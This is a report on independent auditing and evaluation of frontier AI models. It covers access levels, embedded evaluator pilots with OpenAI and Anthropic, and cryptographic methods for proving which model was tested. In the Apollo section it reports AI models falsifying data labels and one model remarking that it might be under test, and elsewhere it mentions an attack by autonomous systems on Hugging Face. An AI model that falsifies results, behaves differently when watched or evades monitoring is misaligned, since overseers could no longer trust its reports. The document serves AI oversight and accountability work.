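| ISAE 3000, where the auditor uses it | A client that wants a clean opinion | The accountant it hires | Enough evidence for the claim | In effect yes, if the claim is about the deployed model |
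| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation that seeks certification | The certifier | Records, staff and processes | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines | An independent auditor, every year | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | Not expressly, though the audit concerns the running service |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models, on request | The Commission or experts it appoints | An API or other technical means, including source code | Not expressly |
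| EU Code of Practice, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Signatories, with two exemptions | Qualified independent evaluators | Whatever is appropriate, without a precise definition | Not expressly |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | None; developers report how far outsiders took part | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Nobody | None; the final law has no audit | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Large frontier developers | An independent auditor, every year | "All materials reasonably necessary", if need be on the premises | Only if the developer's own framework promises a match |
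| White House accord, voluntary | Six companies | An external auditor or evaluator | Not specified in the four layers | Not among the four layers |

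## Evaluators' reports: what access developers have given

Few of these rules specify exactly what a developer must show an outsider, so evaluators usually have to negotiate access. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers typically gave access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms were rarely public. Developers could also influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Since then, several evaluators have published their access terms and described what they could not see.

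### Two scales for comparing audits

Two scales from January 2026 help to compare these arrangements. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade how much an evaluator receives. Their levels combine access to the model with information about it, such as its training data, safeguards and internal test results:

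| Access level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On this reading, a company could let evaluators do little more than ask the model questions and still call it best practice. The scale also classes access as black-box if evaluators can read the model's written reasoning but can't see any of its other internal workings.

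The time evaluators get with a model before release also matters, and it ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Brundage and colleagues grade something else, which is how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how far the auditor has to take the company's word:

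| Assurance level | How the auditor works | What it can conclude about deception | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses one system | Very little; it may catch honest errors | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | It can contradict some false statements but cannot rule out deception | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
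| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Stronger evidence, but not enough to rule out deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Takes the least for granted | It can rule out deception serious enough to affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

The top two levels cannot yet be achieved, for both technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor needs evidence that the company could not have forged, about its systems and practices as well as about a single model. Brundage and colleagues consider the necessary technology and procedures too immature. They call for research to make these audits feasible at a reasonable cost, and for the leading developers to run early trials.

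A high access level does not guarantee a high assurance level, because an auditor with AL3 access to a checkpoint may still have only the provider's word that customers receive that checkpoint.

### Short tests before release

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

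METR had black-box access with somewhat more than minimal information, which falls between AL1 and AL2 by Charnock's definitions. The assurance level was AAL-1 at most, because METR had to take OpenAI's word that one of the models was the final checkpoint.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra remarked in 41% to 51% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given these remarks and the short time available.

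The evaluators had a result that looked about 200 times better than the previous model's, but they told readers not to rely on it. An accountant would call this a disclaimer of opinion. A bank that saw the result without the warning would have concluded that it could rely on it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Evaluators can also review a developer's safety case, its written argument that a model is safe enough. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR drew on its own measurements of the model and other public evidence, and Anthropic also gave it a non-public version of the report.

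In August, Anthropic published a longer report, *Risk Report* (2026). Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that deliberately engineered misalignment, which would presumably include a planted trigger, poses little risk.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the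 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from these examples that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since details of weak monitoring could help someone evade it. But the omission affected what readers would believe, and nobody could have corrected for it by reading the public report more carefully.

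The access scale fits this review poorly because the reviewers did not test a model. They read one document by the company under review, which limits the assurance to AAL-1. If the document described the wrong checkpoint, or omitted a problem from both versions, the reviewers would probably not have found out.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but readers would not have seen a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

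### More access, and less to publish

METR saw much more in its next engagement with Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. For a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic.

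METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with only the public report would have found it harder to challenge the company on this point.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both papers. This time it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the overall risk, to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions. They also had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether their findings depended on the redacted information. They included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

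Better access therefore gave METR stronger evidence, but readers can check less of it and have to trust METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Financial auditors also keep their clients' records confidential, but in the United States a public oversight board can inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could read the redacted evidence and judge whether METR's conclusions followed from it.

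This engagement probably came closer to AAL-2 than any earlier one. It did not reach AAL-4, because the evidence still came from Anthropic's own records and staff.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works on the developer's premises and in its systems for a period. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, describes the aim as employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. It recommends that developers start immediately and that the assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

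The main argument for embedding evaluators is that a test of the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. A company may also use a model internally long before selling it, and the danger depends partly on the company's own controls.

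Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar "employee-like access". By September 22, OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

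On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. The pilots concentrate on models during training and internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of three of them, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its own terms:

| Assessor | What it is to examine | Models and records covered |
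|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
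| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform |

METR's pilot also includes a planned test of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI and METR first agreed on the training run and the access, and METR may set its own priorities within those limits. This gives METR more freedom than an evaluator has when it receives a list of approved tests.

The pilots differ in how much the public would learn from them. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Transluce and Apollo have both promised public reports.

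### What the assessors may see and publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions of access in the most detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can run some of its own tools and tests on the available models. It can also request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

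Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Accountants whose access is restricted escalate in much the same way, but if that fails they must qualify or disclaim their opinion, whereas Transluce only promises to explain the effect.

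Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee will receive the complete version.

The ban on internal-only results could affect the bank even though it can buy only released models, because a company may release an internal model later or use it to help train the next one. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception by an internal model, the bank would want to know whether the same tests had cleared its assistant. Transluce could report the finding to the board committee but not to the bank.

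Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would work inside OpenAI for four months. The team planned two public reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and the other on tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

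Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions that business customers receive a more heavily compressed version of the model than the one Apollo tested. Apollo could publish this if it found the change in OpenAI's records or OpenAI confirmed it in writing. Otherwise, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something an employee had told Apollo.

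There is a reasonable case for this rule. An employee may be mistaken, an evaluator may misunderstand a casual remark, and a formal attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. But the written representations that accountants collect only supplement other evidence, whereas OpenAI can keep its staff's evidence out of a report by refusing to attest to it. Readers should treat a refused attestation as a scope limitation and ask what the employee might have said that the company was unwilling to confirm.

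The assessors also can't talk freely to all of OpenAI's employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. An engineer who is not on the list therefore couldn't report a swapped checkpoint to Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

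OpenAI's spokesperson replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce agrees that its staff will see information outside evaluators have not generally had, but says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

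The pilots go well beyond a few days with an API but fall short of Altman's promise. On paper, Apollo's and Transluce's pilots offer about AL2 information, and they could reach AAL-2 if the assessors can check OpenAI's statements against original records. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge.

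### The dispute over Apollo's access

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators had signed up expecting to see more.

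Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, defended the company's record and said it had acted on safety as well as talked about it.

The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because Meinke was describing the full scope of the assessment and Chen was describing the initial access. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would assess four claims in two stages, and the list of models and records it published applied to the first stage. If OpenAI meant only to start with one part of one model's training, Apollo may have complained too early. But if OpenAI never intended to provide more, Apollo could not do the assessment that both had announced.

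Even as a first step, access to one part of one model's training looks narrower than what OpenAI announced. OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data and records of interventions, though the word "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had promised and was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment. Nightingale is not a neutral party, since its founder had already criticised the programme in November, but its reasoning is sound. The other three claims concern tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind subversion, and records of one part of a training run would provide little evidence about those.

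Apollo had accepted the pilot with reservations. It had said earlier that the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore the findings. The talks were continuing as of December 5.

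The dispute does not show that OpenAI is hiding anything. A company might narrow an assessment to save staff time, protect a secret or conceal a problem, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. But if Apollo publishes a favourable report, readers will need to know how much of the company it covered. A finding that one part of one model's training did not reward subversion would be useful to OpenAI's engineers, but the bank could not tell from it whether its assistant was safe.

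### Three ways to give an auditor the weights

Access to documents and staff does not replace access to the weights. A developer can give an auditor access to the weights in three main ways: handing over a copy, letting the auditor work on the developer's premises, or running the auditor's experiments remotely without letting the auditor download anything. The last two are forms of what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

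A copy of the model gives the auditor the most freedom. The auditor can run and fine-tune it without the provider seeing the questions or altering the answers, and can repeat a test a year later even if the provider has withdrawn the model. Charnock and colleagues consider such stable access important for checking results, because it prevents developers from disclosing only their best runs. But a provider cannot reliably take a copy back. Many audit firms also lack the expensive hardware that a large model needs.

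When an auditor works on site, the weights stay in the provider's building. The auditor can also ask to see the servers, deployment records and serving layer, which a copy of the weights does not include. If the bank wants to know whether the service runs the audited checkpoint, the auditor is more likely to find out on site than in its own office. However, the provider owns the machines and may be able to watch the tests. OpenAI's protocols call for a secure on-site environment, and Transluce will use devices and infrastructure that the company supplies.

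Remote experiments are the easiest to offer to several auditors. The auditor sends instructions through a special API, and the provider's system returns activations, gradients or other results without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access. This access helps an auditor search an honest provider's model for flaws, but a dishonest provider could run the experiments on a different model. Goyal and colleagues found that even detectors with access to a model's hidden layers are unreliable at catching swapped answers.

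| Form of access | Main advantage for the auditor | Main risk for the provider | What a dishonest provider could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Private tests that it can repeat later | Theft or a leak from the auditor | Hand over a checkpoint that customers do not receive |
| On-site use | Possible access to servers, records and staff | Auditors learn trade secrets | Prepare the machines and records, or watch the tests and adapt |
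| Remote experiments | Many white-box methods without special premises | Reverse engineering from the results | Return results from another model |

None of the three proves by itself which model is in service. An auditor could combine them, for example by taking a digital fingerprint of the weights it studied on site and comparing that fingerprint with the files on the production servers, but it would still need to know that those servers handled the customers' questions. Secure hardware could make this check less dependent on the provider. It could also let an auditor run private tests without receiving a copy of the model, but Charnock and colleagues note that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations.

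### Theft and trade secrets

Theft of the weights is the most serious objection to giving auditors a copy. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of losing its weights each year, and five audit firms with their own copies each have the same chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 6%. It would be higher if an audit firm had weaker security than the developer. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse to send out copies of its most capable models, but this doesn't justify refusing all white-box access.

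Embedding evaluators at the developer addresses much of this objection. GovAI argues that embedding can provide deeper access under stronger security controls, since the sensitive material does not have to leave the developer. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and list safeguards that other industries already use, including temporary accounts that expire automatically, background checks, escorts and logs of every file an auditor opens.

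Even limited access carries some risk. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator who can fine-tune a model or study its filters may learn how to bypass the filters. A malicious evaluator could also misuse a version without safeguards, for example to plan a cyberattack. Working on-site reduces the risk of theft more than the risk that evaluators will remember what they learned.

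Some of the safeguards also make deception easier. A log of the files an auditor opens helps catch theft, but the provider can also use it to infer what the auditor suspects. Under the principle of least privilege, evaluators see only what they need for their work, and if the provider decides what they need, it can leave out records that would reveal its deception. It would be better if a security team that answers to the board kept the logs and the staff who train and serve the model could not see them. Charnock and colleagues recommend separating duties in general, though mainly to prevent leaks.

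Trade secrets are harder to protect than files, because an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Non-disclosure agreements help, and OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too secret for the auditors to read. The usefulness of such a summary would depend on who controlled the system, because a summary from the provider's own model would be little better than the provider's own account.

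Redaction keeps secrets out of the published report, but it can also remove much of the evidence, as METR's November assessment shows. Developers have a legitimate reason to hide methods that would help a competitor, but they should rarely need to hide whether an auditor checked which model was in service. The bank could ask for that fact without learning how the model works.

### Cost and time

Deep access also takes more time and resources. Apollo's plan calls for six people over four months, or 24 person-months if they all work full time, while its test of Astra took three days. The developer must provide computing power, secure space and staff to answer questions. Charnock and colleagues add that the staff who know how to set up the safeguards may not have time to do it, and that a long evaluation could delay a release.

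They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Continuous assessment of the kind GovAI recommends could also reduce delays, because evaluators who already know the systems would not have to start from scratch shortly before each release. It would cost more overall. A few extra salaries could matter to a small company, but a developer that sells models to banks and hospitals would have a weak case for refusing because of them.

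Charnock and colleagues also point out that developers often volunteer for outside assessments, and suggest that the benefits of wider access might therefore outweigh the drawbacks. This is not very strong evidence, because developers volunteer on terms they have agreed to. Their volunteering shows that limited access is worthwhile to them, but not that they would benefit from giving more.

### Evaluators who depend on the developer

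An evaluator can lose its independence without taking any money. OpenAI chose the four organisations in its pilots. It also approves Transluce's staff, decides on their requests and reads Transluce's report before publication. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason not to offend the developer. Transluce hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final.

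Transluce reduces the financial pressure by accepting no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in its favour, but a firm that its client might buy would not normally qualify as an independent auditor.

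Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between industry and audit work. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. These measures address money and careers better than access, since even an unpaid evaluator can feel pressure if the developer decides which evaluators to invite back. Having an outside body assign the evaluators would do more to reduce that pressure.

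So far, the evaluators have not acted as if developers had captured them. METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report far from adequate even though Anthropic could veto their review, Apollo would not treat Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as reassuring, and Meinke criticised OpenAI during negotiations. But the public sees only published reviews, and the evaluators most willing to complain may not be typical. The quarterly reports GovAI recommends would also help here, because readers would notice if one were missing.

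## Engineering trials: proving which model was tested without handing it over

An auditor who has studied a provider's weights still has to confirm that the bank's service runs on them, and most of the evidence for that comes from the provider. Engineers have built several tools that make this evidence harder to fake. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function computes a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second file with the same hash, because each attempt has a probability of about 2^−256 of succeeding.

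Suppose the provider publishes the hash of its weights before the audit in March. The audit firm hashes the files it receives and prints the result in the certificate. If the bank later obtains the weights to run on its own servers, it can hash its copy, and a different result means that its files differ from those the firm audited. The provider can publish the hash safely because nobody can work out the weights from it.

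The bank also needs to know who published the hash. With model signing, the developer adds a digital signature, which anyone can check with the developer's public key. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. The signature shows who published the files and that nobody has altered them since.

Compressing a model's weights changes their hash, and so does replacing them with another company's model, so a hash can't show how much a model has changed. If the provider hosts the assistant, the bank never receives any files to hash, so a dishonest provider could publish the audited model's hash on its website and run a different model.

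### Hardware that reports what it has loaded

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of a processor, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. Intel and AMD sell processors that can isolate a whole virtual machine this way, and NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics chips that run most AI models. Remote attestation lets a distant party check what an enclave has loaded.

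*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and these hashes make up the enclave's measurement. The user sends the enclave a random number, and the chip signs a report containing the measurement, the user's number and a public key that the enclave has just created.

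The user's number prevents the operator from replaying an old report. The fresh key prevents the operator from showing the bank a genuine report from one machine while having another machine answer the bank's questions. The bank encrypts its questions with that key, so only the enclave described in the report can read them.

A measurement is useful only if the user knows which software produces it. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file, so outsiders can compute the expected measurement themselves. The software must also be harmless. If it lets an administrator log in remotely, the administrator can change the code after the chip has signed the report. The lowest layer, the chip maker's firmware, is closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer.

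### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used enclaves to link an audit to the service that customers use afterwards. For the bank's assistant, an empty enclave would first create a key and issue a signed report proving that it is running the agreed software. The provider would then encrypt its model with that key and upload it, and the audit firm would do the same with its test code and 400 loan enquiries. The test would run inside the enclave in a sandbox, which prevents the model and the test code from tampering with the rest of the system.

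Only an overall score leaves the enclave. The hardware signs a report that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions, and a public registry records the report. Later, the provider starts a second enclave to serve customers. This enclave downloads the audit report, hashes the model the provider loads and shuts down if that hash does not match the one in the report. Each answer the bank receives comes with a signed report that links the question, the answer, the model's hash and the audit score.

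The provider never sees the audit questions, so it cannot prepare answers to them or write a filter that recognises them. If it submits one checkpoint and serves another, their hashes differ.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues therefore used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising news articles and toxic responses:

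| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | Same model without enclave, 4 cores | Uncompressed model on a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip. By their own prices, however, that figure is for an ordinary processor without the enclave, and the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip.

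If each of the 400 loan enquiries drew a 200-token answer, the audit would be practical, taking about 12 hours and costing less than $5. But a customer would have to wait almost two minutes for each answer, which is too slow for a chat service. Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics chips with enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of under 5% extra computation for the H100.

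The protocol lets a provider have a compressed copy audited while serving the full model. A separate enclave compresses the model and signs a report linking the hashes of the two versions. This proves that the compressed copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. A dishonest provider could try to train the full model so that a fault disappears on compression. The bank should insist that the audited and served models have the same hash.

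The auditor also learns less than in an ordinary black-box audit. It receives a score without the answers, so it cannot follow up on an odd answer or check whether the grading program scored an answer incorrectly.

### Adding the instructions to the record

A model with the same weights can behave differently if the provider changes the system prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design that measures the instructions as well as the weights. The design is for a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to the model, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the same rules applied to everyone.

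For each application, the enclave would sign a record that Bicakci calls an attested evaluation bundle. It contains:

- hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text and everything the model received;
- the measurement of the model, scoring rules, prompt template and software;
- the model's assessment and its hash, with a timestamp from an outside authority.

An appeal board could then compare the measurement with a manifest, a list of approved hashes that the agency had signed and published in advance. The board would not need to see the rules.

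The same record would let the bank detect a changed system prompt without reading the prompt. But a provider that keeps the manifest can approve its own changes, so Bicakci recommends that a regulator, standards body or consortium keep it instead. Bicakci has not built a prototype, and part of the design stays outside the enclave. The agency removes hidden text, such as an invisible instruction to award full marks, from each application beforehand, and the board must rely on logs to check that the agency removed nothing else.

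### Trials with frontier developers

Developers have tried enclaves mainly because they want to keep their weights secret and evaluators want to keep their questions secret. A developer that has seen the questions might train on them, even by accident.

The nonprofit OpenMined ran a first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The trial therefore tested the procedure for preparing and approving an evaluation more than it tested the protection of secrets. With everyone on one call, that procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing time.

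On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets. According to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, outside evaluators tested a Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights, and Google could not see their prompts. Trask and colleagues identify the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and describe two evaluations on an H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that researches AI auditing, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from a reserve set that no model had processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's responses in its test, so they could examine individual answers, which Attestable Audits does not allow.

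Each side has to approve the other's code before the enclave runs it, since hostile code could copy the prompts or weights out. But the code that runs a commercial model is a trade secret. So each side can black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data anywhere, such as adding two tables of numbers.

Google could not rewrite all of its code this way in the time available, so AVERI knowingly accepted some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Outsiders also could not rebuild Google's enclave operating system and get an identical file, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all three weaknesses, which left AVERI relying on Google at several points, although the technology is meant to avoid that.

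The trial still protected the questions far better than sending them through an ordinary API. But it matters more to the bank whether the tested model is the one on sale, and *Double Blind Evals* describes no comparison with the public Gemini service. Google could have loaded any checkpoint. A hash from the test could show whether the two models match only if the public service also ran in an enclave that reported its own hash. The trial's enclave also held only one graphics chip, while the largest models need many. The researchers plan to try a multi-chip setup next.

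Other organisations are working on parts of this. NIST, the US standards agency, is collaborating with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. Anthropic has sketched a confidential service in which a keyserver checks that a machine is trustworthy before allowing it to decrypt data, and it is exploring whether outside parties could run the keyservers. If the bank's auditor ran one, the provider could decrypt the bank's questions only on machines the auditor had approved.

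### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. To use one for a language model, the provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to be proved as

y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the prompt, y the response, W the committed weights, and r a random seed that the provider did not choose. F is the exact calculation that turns them into a response. The bank can check the proof on an ordinary computer. If the provider altered the response or used other weights, it could produce a valid proof only with negligible probability.

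The provider would prove that the committed weights produced each answer to the test questions, and that the score follows from those answers. The auditor learns the answers and the score, while the weights stay secret. A customer who later doubts a response can ask the provider to prove that it came from the same committed weights. South and colleagues built an early system of this kind in 2024. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. Also in 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended the idea to training. The provider proves that the committed weights resulted from training on a committed dataset, then proves that its answers to an auditor's questions about the data or the model are correct. They demonstrated this on recommendation and image models, which are much smaller than a chat assistant.

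Slow proving was long the main obstacle. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove one token from a model with 7 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that another system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a complete calculation by a model of the same size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) found that proving time grows more slowly than the model, rising from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds as the number of parameters increased 104-fold.

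Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a far larger model. Solberg reports that it proves responses from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for any one token:

| System | Parameters in the model | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One calculation | 388 seconds |
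| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, 16 billion in use | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 |

The systems ran on different hardware and did not prove quite the same thing, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. Despite its speed, FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a response as to compute it. The start-up Attestable has also announced practical proofs. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, these are limited for now to 16,000 tokens and rest on early results from a single H100.

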